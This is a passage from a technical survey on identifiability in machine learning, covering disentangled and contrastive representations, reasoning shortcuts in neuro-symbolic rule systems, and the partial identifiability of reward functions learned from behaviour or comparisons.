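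For every decoder that uses z, there is another that uses f(z) and produces the same data. A representation that is disentangled with respect to z is entangled with respect to f(z). But the theorem covers arbitrary data sets, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that real data may have structure that favours some solutions. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success needs both a learner biased towards particular solutions and data for which those solutions are the true ones.

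### What varied with the random seed

Locatello and colleagues tested existing methods by training more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known factors. They used six variants of the VAE, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, and kept the architecture and optimiser fixed. They then compared the learned factors with the true ones using six measures of disentanglement.

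On average, the choice of variant explained 37 per cent of the variance in scores. Variant and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and Locatello and colleagues attribute the rest to the random seed. A model with a good seed and a poor penalty strength often outscored one with a bad seed and a good penalty strength. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version of the study covering more than 14,000 models and eight data sets, again found that seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

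The theorem does not predict how much the seed will matter. These VAEs also did not treat all rotations equally, because their encoders estimate a separate uncertainty for each factor, which can fit some rotations better than others.

Good runs were also hard to tell from bad ones without knowing the true factors. Scores that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, showed no consistent relation to disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues also tried reusing the settings that had scored best in one run. The resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in 80.7 per cent of trials with a new seed on the same data set, and in 59.3 per cent on a different data set.

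The penalties did not always have the intended effect. A VAE's encoder outputs a distribution over codes for each picture. Stronger penalties generally made codes sampled from these distributions less correlated, as intended. But researchers normally use the mean of each distribution as the representation, and the means became more correlated in all but one of the variants examined.

### How an extra observed variable helps

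The factors become identifiable again if their distribution changes with an auxiliary variable that the learner can observe, such as a class label or the time segment of a measurement. In the disc example, suppose both factors have variance 1 in the first segment, but the variance of size rises to 4 in the second. The 45-degree rotation leaves the factors independent in the first segment, but gives them a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in the second. A solution has to make the factors independent in every segment, which rules out this rotation.

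Khemakhem and colleagues turn this into a theorem for nonlinear decoders. Given u, each of the n factors must be independent of the others and follow an exponential-family distribution, a broad class that includes the Gaussian. Such a distribution depends on u through k parameters, each multiplying a function of the factor called a sufficient statistic. The main conditions are:

1. Different values of the factors give different observations once the noise is removed.
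2. The noise is independent of the factors and meets a technical condition that allows one to remove its effect from the data distribution.
3. The sufficient statistics are differentiable almost everywhere, and none is a linear combination of the others.
4. There are nk + 1 values of u at which the parameters vary in nk linearly independent ways.

For five Gaussian factors whose means and variances both depend on u, k is 2, so the theorem requires at least 11 values of u.

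Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch the proof for k = 1 without noise. Let s_i be the i-th factor computed from x, q_i its sufficient statistic and λ_i(u) the parameter that depends on u. Then

log p(x | u) = Σ [b_i(s_i) + λ_i(u) · q_i(s_i)] + log |det J(x)|,

where b_i is a fixed function and J holds the derivatives of the inverse decoder. The normalising constants are left out, since they do not depend on x. Subtracting the same equation for another value u0 cancels every term that does not depend on u and leaves

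Σ (λ_i(u) − λ_i(u0)) · q_i(s_i).

If a second model fits the data equally well, its version of this sum must be the same up to a constant. With n sufficiently different values of u besides u0, one can solve the resulting equations for the second model's statistics. These are a linear function of the first model's, which reduces the unlimited nonlinear ambiguity to a linear one.

Further conditions usually reduce the linear ambiguity to a reordering of the factors, but Gaussian factors can be exceptions. If only their means change with u, the rotation problem remains. If only their variances change, the statistic is the square of the factor, so the factor's sign is lost.

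In simulations with five factors and 40 time segments, the method of Khemakhem and colleagues recovered factors whose average correlation with the true ones was above 0.95. An ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover them. An earlier method, which trains a classifier to predict the time segment from x, recovers the factors in theory. But when Khemakhem and colleagues made the segment predictable from a single observed variable, the classifier became accurate without separating the factors.

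The theorem applies to continuous observations. Khemakhem and colleagues first claimed that it extended to discrete ones, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their experiments suggest that identification is possible from discrete observations too, but results on language models, whose data are discrete, need a different argument.

Extra constraints can also come from sources besides an auxiliary variable. In a time series, the factors may be independent of each other at every time lag as well as at the same moment, which rules out many false solutions. Another approach is to restrict the decoder, but it is easy to restrict it too much. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that a decoder whose matrix of derivatives must be orthogonal everywhere can only rotate, reflect and shift the factors.

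### A symmetry put in on purpose

Contrastive learning creates its own extra information through augmentations, which are random alterations such as cropping an image or distorting its colours. The objective trains the encoder to give two altered copies of the same image similar codes, and to give different images dissimilar codes. Without the second requirement, the encoder could give every image the same code.

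In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) divide the factors into content c, which augmentation never changes, and style s, which it may change. An image is x = f(c, s) and its altered copy is x̃ = f(c, s̃). The encoder g minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)).

The first term penalises differences between the two codes. H is the entropy of the codes, which is greatest when they spread evenly over their permitted range. The usual contrastive loss approximates this objective when there are many images to compare.

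The theorem states that any smooth encoder that minimises this objective has the form g(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h. The code contains everything about content and nothing about style. The conditions are:

1. The function f is smooth and invertible, and so is its inverse.
2. The factors have a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere.
3. Every style factor has some chance of changing, and the factors that change together can move in any direction from their current values.
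4. The code has as many dimensions as there are content factors.

Content and style need not be independent, and content may cause style. The proof uses Darmois's construction to build an encoder that depends only on content and spreads its codes evenly, which minimises both terms of the objective. Every minimiser must therefore give both copies the same code. If an encoder's code depended on style, the two copies would get different codes with positive probability, so no minimiser can depend on style.

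Here the objective penalises the encoder for keeping a difference in style, so the theorem predicts that the final code will erase that difference. A rotation of Gaussian factors, by contrast, leaves a distinction undetermined. The individual content factors are also undetermined, because h can mix them in any invertible way.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this on simulated data with five content and five style factors. They measured how well a regression could predict the factors from the code, using R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for none. Content scored between 0.98 and 1.00 throughout. Style scored at most 0.07 when all factors were independent and 0.80 when content influenced style. The 0.80 is partly unavoidable, since content then carries information about style. But style scored 0.37 even when the two groups were independent of each other and only factors within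 the same group were dependent. A code containing only content would have scored about 0 on style in that case, so the encoder had kept some information about style.

### What each augmentation removed

A harder test used Causal3DIdent, a set of rendered images that von Kügelgen and colleagues built from seven classes of object, such as teapots and hares. The object's position, rotation and hue vary, as do the spotlight and the background. The table gives a linear classifier's accuracy in predicting the object's class (chance is about 0.14) and R² for the other factors.

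| Augmentation | Class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Image rotation | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
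| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Colour distortion removed most information about hue, and cropping alone removed position and rotation. Rotating the image removed the object's position as well as its rotation, because it also moves anything off-centre. Designers therefore cannot always tell from an augmentation's name which factors it will affect.

The theorem was worse at predicting which factors would remain in the code. None of these augmentations changes the object's class, so class should have remained every time. With small crops alone, however, class accuracy fell to chance. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that the encoder relied on shortcuts, and background hue is a likely one, since it is the same in both crops. When they changed the factors directly and re-rendered the scene, instead of altering the finished image, class accuracy was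 1.00 in every case.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that crops and colour distortion together isolate class as the only content, but their scores do not support this. Position and rotation, which crops alone had removed, reappeared in the combined runs with scores of 0.69 and 0.56. The object's properties partly depend on its class in this data set, so a code containing class would predict them to some extent. But that dependence is unlikely to explain scores this high, because position scored only 0.16 and rotation 0.28 when the researchers changed each one directly in the scene. Crops alone may have removed position largely because background hue offered an easier way to match the copies, which colour distortion takes away.

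Training with image-level augmentations departs from the theorem's assumptions in several ways. Colour distortion produces more kinds of variation than the single hue factor in the scenes, and one operation can change several factors in a linked way, which may violate the third condition. Training also uses limited data and may not reach the best possible solution.

What the code holds depends on its size as well as on the augmentations. In the simulated data, a code with fewer dimensions than content factors held a mixture of those factors. When the code had more dimensions than content factors, the encoder used the spare ones for style, because this raised the entropy. Nobody knows the number of content factors in real images, so designers have to guess how large to make the code. These results concern only the final code, and earlier layers can hold information that it lacks.

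### When a joint-embedding objective recovers the factors

Joint-embedding methods train an encoder to give similar codes to different views of the same scene, without reconstructing the image. One of them, LeJEPA, adds a penalty that pushes the codes towards a standard Gaussian distribution with independent components. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) examines when such codes recover the factors behind the data.

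They start with n independent standard Gaussian factors. The related view has factors

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. An unknown function turns the factors into observations, and h(z) denotes the code that the encoder finally produces. If the codes have exactly the desired Gaussian distribution, the average squared distance between the two codes is at least 2(1 − ρ)n. It reaches this minimum only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection.

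The proof splits each component of the code into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts. The linear part has correlation ρ between the two views, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73. Any nonlinear part therefore makes the codes agree less, so the best code is linear. This rules out the nonlinear ambiguities in Darmois's construction and leaves only a rotation. The rotation does not affect a planner whose costs depend only on distances, but each component of the code may mix several factors.

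Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. If a world's factors are independent, have the same distribution in both views and change by additive noise, linear recovery is guaranteed only if the factors are Gaussian. Linear ICA, by contrast, cannot separate Gaussian factors. The two results are compatible because ICA seeks the individual factors, while Klindt and colleagues accept any rotation of them.

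Training never reaches the minimum exactly, so they bound the error. Let δ be the excess in the distance between views, after allowing for the scale of the codes, and let ε be the distance of the codes' covariance matrix from the identity. The mean squared distance from the nearest rotation of the true factors is then at most

D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)).

For ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 0.12.

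In simulations with up to 1,024 Gaussian factors, LeJEPA recovered them with R² above 0.999. When Klindt and colleagues varied the distribution of the factors, linear recovery was best for Gaussian factors. The results assume that the code has as many dimensions as there are factors, and what happens when it doesn't is an open problem. Observations alone also cannot show whether the factors behind real data are Gaussian.

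Klindt and colleagues then trained encoders on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution and made the two views highly correlated, R² reached 0.95. When the angles came from the movements of an arm trained to reach targets, R² never exceeded 0.50. Those movements broke several of the theorem's assumptions, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of non-Gaussian factors. But both cases used the same arm, rendering and objective, which illustrates their general point that identifiability depends jointly on the world that generates the data and the learner's objective.

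## Rules that wrong concepts can satisfy

Another way to identify hidden factors is to supply a rule that connects them to a known answer. Neuro-symbolic systems do this with a neural network that turns an input into concepts and fixed rules that turn the concepts into an answer. In a standard test, the network reads two handwritten digits and the rule adds them. Labelling every concept is expensive, so the training data usually include only the answers, and designers rely on the rule to make the network learn the intended concepts.

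Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, gave the first systematic account of how this fails. They define a reasoning shortcut as a set of learned concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but differs from the true concepts. Let g be the true concepts behind an input, α(g) the concepts that the network reports, and β(g) the answer that the rule derives from g. If each input has definite concepts and they determine the answer, the network gets every training answer right exactly when

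β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

The intended solution is α(g) = g, and any other α that meets the condition is a shortcut. The intended solution and the shortcuts form an equivalence class, and for small tasks one can count its members before training.

### Exclusive-or

The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Flipping both bits leaves it unchanged, so a network that labels every input bit of 0 as 1 and every input bit of 1 as 0 still gets every exclusive-or right, even if all four pairs appear in training.

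If the network processes both bits together, it can map each of the four inputs to either of the two bit pairs that give the correct answer. That gives 2⁴ = 16 solutions, of which 15 are shortcuts. If each reported bit can depend only on its own true bit, only two solutions remain, the intended one and the one that flips both bits.

Marconato and colleagues tested a three-bit version, in which the answer is 1 if an odd number of bits are 1. They trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic system on all eight inputs and kept only models that fitted the answers well. These models all learned shortcuts, but none did when the researchers made each reported bit depend only on its own true bit. On the digit-addition task, the same change cut the share of models with shortcuts from 83–100 per cent to zero.

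This restriction alone would still allow three shortcuts in the three-bit task, because flipping any two bits preserves the answer. One way to impose the restriction is to use the same network for every bit, which also removes these shortcuts. A shared network can only flip all three bits or none, and flipping all three changes the answer. Sharing would not help with two bits, because the network could still flip both and preserve the answer.

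### Pedestrians and red lights

Suppose a car's rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the concepts are written as a pair (pedestrian, red light), only (0, 0) means go, while (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) all mean stop. For each of the three stopping pairs, a network that sees the whole scene can report any of the three and still satisfy the rule. This gives 3³ = 27 solutions, 26 of which are shortcuts. In one shortcut, the network reports every pedestrian as a red light.

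The names in a rule make it easy to overlook that the wrong concepts can satisfy it. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out that designers tend to assume that a symbol called "pedestrian" will respond to pedestrians. If it doesn't, a self-driving car may stop for a pedestrian but give a nonexistent red light as the reason, and a formal check that the car always stops for pedestrians will test the wrong concept.

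The confusion becomes dangerous when another system reuses the concepts. In the 2023 paper's example, an ambulance may ignore red lights in an emergency, so if its network classifies pedestrians as red lights, it would not stop for them. Ersoy and colleagues would call this confusion a contingent symmetry, which the ambulance's rule breaks only after training.

Marconato and colleagues found a similar gap on BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts. They measured performance by F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 100. A system trained only on the correct actions scored 71.4 for actions and 39.4 for concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. A network trained on concept labels alone scored 60.3 for concepts. Missing labels therefore account for about 21 points of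 the shortfall, and the difficulty of the pictures accounts for much of the rest.

A second rule can also break a symmetry. In a digit task with only a few training pairs, models trained on sums had concept scores of about zero, and models trained on products scored between 38 and 78. Models trained on both scored above 98.

### Symmetries of a rule set

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) uses group theory to describe the problem. A mapping assigns a concept label to each output of the network, and the solution set contains every mapping that satisfies the rules. The paper focuses on mappings that use each label exactly once. An automorphism is a permutation of the labels that turns every solution into a solution. The automorphisms form the automorphism group, and the orbit of a solution is the set of solutions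 they can turn it into.

In one example, three outputs take the labels 0, 1 and 2. Each label must be one more than the label before it, with 0 following 2. The solutions are (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Rotating the labels turns each solution into the next, so the group has three members and all the solutions lie in one orbit. Swapping two labels always breaks the rule, so a designer who looked only for swaps would miss both shortcuts (the unintended solutions). Labelling a single output is enough to identify the intended solution.

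A group is trivial if its only member leaves every label unchanged. Takemura and colleagues point out that a trivial group does not guarantee a unique solution. For instance, suppose the rule has no wrap-around and requires only that the second label be one more than the first. The solutions are (0, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 0). The only permutation that turns the first solution into the second also turns the second into (2, 0, 1), which breaks the rule. The group is therefore trivial although a shortcut exists. The conditions that would guarantee a unique solution are still an open question.

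*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) also treats shortcuts as orbits, and proposes averaging a model's concept predictions over the group. In the exclusive-or task, a model that put all its probability on (0, 1) would then split it equally between (0, 1) and (1, 0), which is correct because the answer does not distinguish them. Averaging does not help with alternatives that no symmetry connects, such as the two solutions above.

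### A separate permutation for each position

Takemura and colleagues use a symmetry group that applies the same permutation to every output, which makes sense only if all outputs share one set of labels. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) shows that in several benchmarks they do not. One of these benchmarks, CLE4EVR, shows two objects, each with one of two colours, three shapes, two materials and three sizes. The rule requires the objects to match in colour, shape and material. Ignoring size, 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations of values satisfy it.

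One could make a single permutation fit this task by numbering each attribute's values and padding the shorter lists to three. Colour and material use only 0 and 1, so the permutation can only swap those two numbers and must leave 2 unchanged. Xu instead gives each position its own permutation of its own values. The table compares these two methods with a third that uses one permutation for each kind of attribute.

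| Permutations allowed | Size of group | Orbits | Pairs of solutions that no symmetry links |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per position | 24 | 1 | 0% |
| One per kind of attribute | 24 | 1 | 0% |
| One for everything, after padding | 2 | 6 | 90.91% |

The 90.91 per cent figure is an artefact of how the shapes are numbered. With the shapes in their original order, padding makes cubes and stars interchangeable and sets toroids apart. Reversing the order sets cubes apart instead, though the rule treats all three shapes alike. Takemura and colleagues did not report this figure. Xu calculated it to show what the most direct extension of their definition would give, and does not claim their published counts are wrong.

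A figure of 0 per cent means only that a symmetry links the correct combination to every wrong one that satisfies the rule. The rule can still have shortcuts, as in CLE4EVR, where each correct combination has 11 wrong ones that also satisfy it.

Xu's symmetries fully account for exclusive-or but not for the driving rule. In exclusive-or, the answer 1 has two solutions, (0, 1) and (1, 0), and flipping both bits turns one into the other. "Stop" has three solutions. Yes-or-no concepts can only be relabelled by flipping them, and a flip that preserved the set of solutions would have to pair them up, which is impossible with three. The group for the driving rule therefore contains only the identity, which changes nothing. Exchanging pedestrians with red lights preserves the rule, but it isn't in the group because it swaps two concepts instead of relabelling the values of each.

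The full BDD-OIA rule behaves the same way. It has 20 independent concepts, and 812,250 combinations of them make the car stop without turning. The only symmetry flips the concept "follow", which appears in the written rule but never affects the action. More than 99.999 per cent of pairs of solutions have no symmetry linking them, including the pair that confuses a pedestrian with a red light. Xu proves that, for yes-or-no concepts, symmetries link all the solutions exactly when a system of exclusive-or equations defines those solutions. None of 36 randomly generated logic rules met this condition.

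A broader group of symmetries can explain more pairs. On Kandinsky, a benchmark with three objects of varying shape and colour, relabelling values left 82 per cent of pairs unexplained. Also allowing the objects to change places reduced this to 45 per cent.

### Where trained models made their errors

Xu then tested whether the symmetries of a rule predict the errors of trained models. Ten models learned to add two handwritten digits and ten learned to multiply them. Each model trained on 6,000 random pairs of pictures labeled with the sum or product, and used one network to read both digits. Xu tested every model on 2,000 new pairs, 20 for each of the 100 digit combinations, and counted a shortcut whenever a model misread a digit but still gave the right answer.

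Of the possible answers, 49 (17 sums and 32 products) can each come from more than one digit pair. For 48 of these, symmetries link all the pairs that give the answer. The exception is a product of zero, which has 19 pairs in three orbits: (0, 0) alone, the nine other pairs with 0 first, and the nine other pairs with 0 second. Ten of the 19 pairs have 0 first, but each other digit comes first in only one pair, so a symmetry cannot exchange 0 with another digit.

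| Task | Shortcuts in 20,000 tests | Answer at which they occurred | Within the correct orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, one network | 0 | None | n/a |
| Product, one network | 94 | 0 | 70.2% |
| Sum, a network per digit | 1 | 9 | 100% |
| Product, a network per digit | 101 | 0 | 71.3% |

With one network, all 94 shortcuts occurred at the flagged answer, a product of zero. None occurred in the 34,800 tests with the other 48 answers.

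Twelve of those 48 answers look ambiguous under a stricter definition. If one network reads both digits, any fixed relabelling must treat both positions alike, so equal digits stay equal. For example, it cannot turn (1, 1) into (0, 2), although both add up to 2. Under this definition, the even sums from 2 to 16 and the products 4, 9, 16 and 36 also have more than one orbit. None of them produced a shortcut in 12,000 tests.

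Xu next changed the multiplication rule so that 7 replaced 0 as the absorbing value, meaning that any pair containing a 7 gave the answer 7. In the retrained models, all 33 shortcuts occurred at 7. This is good evidence that the absorbing value, not the shape of a handwritten zero, causes the shortcuts.

The loss shows why an absorbing value matters. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the network gives to zero for the two digits, the probability of a zero product is

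1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Suppose a network is trained on a pair of digits under the rule that at least one of them is zero, and it assigns probabilities p₁ and p₂ to the first and second digits being zero. If the two predictions are treated as independent, the rule is satisfied with probability 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). When p₁ = 0.99, raising p₂ from 0 to 0.5 increases this probability only from 0.99 to 0.995. Once the network recognises one zero, training on that pair therefore hardly corrects its reading of the other digit.

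Simple arithmetic also predicts where the errors occur. When one digit is zero, misreading the other leaves the product unchanged, whereas a nonzero product stays the same only if the model misreads both digits in a compatible way. Xu simulated independent misreadings at each model's error rates, and 99.9 per cent of the resulting shortcuts occurred where the product was zero. The simulation predicted 6.2 shortcuts per model, compared with 9.4 in the trained models, so only the excess needs another explanation. Supplying the true digits for a quarter of the zero-product training pairs did not reduce the number of shortcuts.

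Orbits explain 66 of the 94 shortcuts (about 70 per cent). In these cases, the model misread a non-zero digit as another non-zero digit, for example (0, 1) as (0, 3). In most of the other 28, it misread a non-zero digit as zero. The 70 per cent figure is weak evidence that symmetry guides the errors. If every wrong digit were equally likely, about 80 per cent of such errors would stay within the orbit, because most digits are not zero.

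These shortcuts are also much milder than those Marconato and colleagues found. Xu's models read about 97 per cent of pairs correctly, and the 94 errors are isolated misreadings. When all digit pairs occur in training, no fixed relabelling of the digits preserves every sum or every product, so a network that reads each digit separately cannot adopt a systematic shortcut.

Wrong concepts can also satisfy a rule that has only one orbit. The CLE4EVR rule has one orbit, and twenty models that Xu trained on it made 20,223 errors that preserved the answer. These errors all necessarily stayed within the correct orbit.

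Xu concludes that the rule's symmetries show which wrong concepts are interchangeable with the right ones, the architecture limits which of these a network can express, and training determines which it learns. The digit experiments support the claims about symmetry and training better than the claim about architecture, since giving each digit its own network barely changed the results. Marconato and colleagues' three-bit task is stronger evidence for the role of architecture, because changing the architecture removed every shortcut in that task.

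### The cost of checking a rule set

A single alternative solution proves that a rule set allows shortcuts, and that solution is quick to verify. Proving that a rule set allows no shortcuts may require ruling out every candidate. Problems of this kind belong to the class coNP, and the hardest of them are coNP-complete. No method can solve a coNP-complete problem quickly in every case unless P = NP. Takemura and colleagues proved the first three results in the table and Xu proved the others, for rules written as compact logical circuits.

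| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is the intended solution the only one? | coNP-complete |
| How many shortcuts are there? | #P-complete, the counterpart for counting problems |
| Which smallest selection from a list of concept labels removes them all? | NP-hard |
| Is a given yes-or-no concept irrelevant to the outcome? | coNP-complete |
| Does the rule set have any symmetry? | At least as hard as coNP, under randomised reductions |
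| Does a monotone rule set have any symmetry? | coNP-complete |

Looking for an arbitrary symmetry involves searching for a relabelling and, for each candidate, checking all combinations of concepts to confirm that it works. This places the problem in Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class that contains coNP. For yes-or-no concepts, Xu proves that the problem is not among the hardest in Σ₂ᵖ unless the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly hard classes, collapses to its third level. Most complexity theorists expect no such collapse.

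A rule is monotone if switching a concept on never switches the outcome off, as with the simple stopping rule. Xu proves that the only symmetries of a monotone rule are those that flip irrelevant concepts. We can therefore search for a symmetry by checking one concept at a time for irrelevance, though each check can still be hard.

All these results concern the worst case. Xu could check the driving rule exhaustively because 20 yes-or-no concepts have only about a million combinations, but 60 would have about 10¹⁸. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* recommends converting the rules to a graph and finding its symmetries with existing software, which is practical at scale. The graph could miss symmetries that appear only after the rules are simplified, such as the irrelevance of "follow". Both approaches need explicit formulas, which natural-language rules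 for training language models do not provide.

Takemura and colleagues used a logic solver to search eight benchmarks for shortcuts, stopping at 10,000. Each search took under a second, and six benchmarks had shortcuts even when every label had to appear exactly once. So finding a shortcut in a large rule set may be easy even when proving that none exists is hard.

Removing the shortcuts was harder. Takemura and colleagues' repair method repeatedly finds a shortcut and fixes one concept where the shortcut differs from the intended solution. The four tasks with digits and bits needed only one or two fixes. BDD-OIA needed 21, one for every concept, so the rules did not reduce the labelling needed. On SDD-OIA, a related driving benchmark, the method did not remove all the shortcuts within 100 rounds.

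## Reward functions that behaviour and comparisons cannot separate

The rules in the previous section were explicit formulas, but for many tasks nobody can write down a formula for what counts as good. Designers instead infer a reward function from people's behaviour or their choices between outcomes. Inferring it from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. If designers then use the inferred reward as the objective for training another system, whatever the data left undetermined about the reward carries over to that objective.

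The usual setting is a Markov decision process. An agent in state s takes an action a and moves to a state s′, drawn from a distribution τ(s, a), and receives the reward R(s, a, s′). A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ·R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

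### When a data source is good enough

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a data source as a function f of the reward. For instance, f might map a reward to the behaviour of an expert who pursues it. The invariance partition of f sorts all rewards into equivalence classes, with R₁ and R₂ in the same class exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂).

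A use of the reward is also a function, g, such as the one that turns a reward into its set of optimal policies. The source suffices for the use exactly when

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Every group of f must lie inside a single group of g, in which case f's partition is said to refine g's. The same test also compares data sources. If f's partition refines another source's but not the reverse, f is strictly more informative. If neither refines the other, combining the two sources leaves less ambiguity about the reward function than either does alone.

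If two reward functions lead to the same intermediate result, anything computed from that result alone is also the same for both. For example, many methods first compute a Q-function, the expected return from taking an action in a state and then following some policy. If two rewards have the same Q-function, any method that computes a policy from it gives the same policy for both.

### Potential shaping

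Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, with 0 for states that end the task. Potential shaping replaces R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a trajectory, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and matching terms cancel at every later step. After n steps the total change is γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀), and the first term shrinks to zero as n grows. The return of every full trajectory therefore shifts by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

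Suppose a delivery robot starts at a depot. It can deliver a parcel immediately for a reward of 4, or visit a workshop for a reward of 0 and then deliver the parcel for a reward of 10. Delivery ends the task. Let γ = 0.5, and let Φ be 2 at the depot, 8 at the workshop and 0 at the end.

| Move | Original reward | Change | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to end | 4 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 |
| Depot to workshop | 0 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 2 |
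| Workshop to end | 10 | 0 − 8 = −8 | 2 |

The direct route has a return of 4 under the original reward and 2 under the shaped one. The route through the workshop has returns of 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 and 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. Shaping lowers both routes' returns by 2, so the workshop route stays ahead by 1. Yet the original reward is nonzero only for deliveries, while the shaped reward is 2 for every move.

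Imperfect behaviour does not separate the two rewards either. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β·Q(s, a)), where Q is the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, the robot visits the workshop about 73 per cent of the time under both rewards, because the probability depends only on the difference between the two returns, which is the same under both.

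### Other changes that data can miss

Skalse and colleagues define several further transformations:

- S′-redistribution changes the rewards for the possible next states but keeps their average for each state and action. If an action leads to two states with equal probability, rewards of 10 and 0 become interchangeable with 0 and 10.
- An optimality-preserving transformation allows any change that leaves the same actions optimal in every state. Raising the robot's reward for delivering from the workshop from 10 to 10,000 is one example.
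- Masking lets the reward vary freely on a chosen set of transitions, such as those that can never occur.

A transformation of the reward function to R′ preserves optimality if each state s can be given a new value Ψ(s) such that, for every action a, the average of R′(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′) over next states S′ is at most Ψ(s), with equality for only the actions that were optimal before.

The table shows what remains undetermined about the reward function even with unlimited data and a correct model of how people produce the data. A fragment is any finite part of a trajectory, and a complete trajectory begins in a starting state. The last column applies only to the environment in which people produced the data.

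| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect | Enough to find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Optimality-preserving transformations | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational policy | S′-redistribution and potential shaping | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Changes on impossible transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with equal Φ at every starting state, and changes on unreachable transitions | Yes |
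| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least positive scaling and changes on impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of rewards and keeps zero at zero | Not always |

The first row applies only when every optimal action is observed. Without that condition, a reward of zero everywhere would fit any behaviour, since it makes every action optimal. The row also assumes that the policy itself is known, not just recorded trajectories. Trajectories from an optimal agent provide little information about states it never visits, except that entering them cannot be better than what the agent did.

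### Why noisy comparisons reveal more

In the standard model of noisy comparisons, a person prefers fragment 2 to fragment 1 with probability

exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)).

People then make more mistakes when the returns are close, so their error rate reveals the size of the difference. Skalse and colleagues prove this by comparing a single step with a fragment of no steps, whose return is 0. If people prefer the step with probability p, its reward is

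R = (1/β) · log(p / (1 − p)).

With β = 1, a reward of 1 gives p = 0.73 and a reward of 2 gives p = 0.88. A person who never made mistakes would prefer the step every time in both cases, so the comparison would show only that the step's reward was positive.

This missing information can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent makes one choice, between a safe action that gives a reward of 4 and a risky one that gives 10 or 0 with equal probability. Noiseless comparisons of the outcomes show only that 10 is better than 4 and 4 is better than 0. Replacing the 10 with 6 preserves this order but lowers the risky action's average reward from 5 to 3, which makes the safe action better. Asking people to compare the safe outcome with the gamble itself would show which action is better.

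Comparisons of longer fragments can sometimes separate reward functions that comparisons of shorter ones cannot. If doing one action twice is exactly as good as doing another once, the tie fixes the ratio of their rewards. Skalse and colleagues use such a case to show that noiseless comparisons can determine the reward up to scale in some environments.

The advantage of noise depends heavily on the model of people's errors being right. If people made mistakes 10 per cent of the time however large the difference in return, their errors would carry no information about its size. If β is unknown, so is the scale of the reward, although this does not affect which policy is optimal. Few people would be asked to compare a step with nothing. If people compare only complete trajectories from one starting state, even noisy comparisons cannot separate the robot's two rewards. Reward models for text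 use the same formula for comparisons. The results assume that evaluators see everything relevant to the return.

### When the environment changes

An ambiguity in the reward function can be harmless in the environment where designers collect the data but harmful in another. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or B with equal probability, and the true rewards are 10 for A and 0 for B. If the data determine only the average, 5, any rewards a for A and b for B with a + b = 10 fit equally well. In a new environment where the same action leads to A with probability 0.9, these pairs of rewards give different averages.

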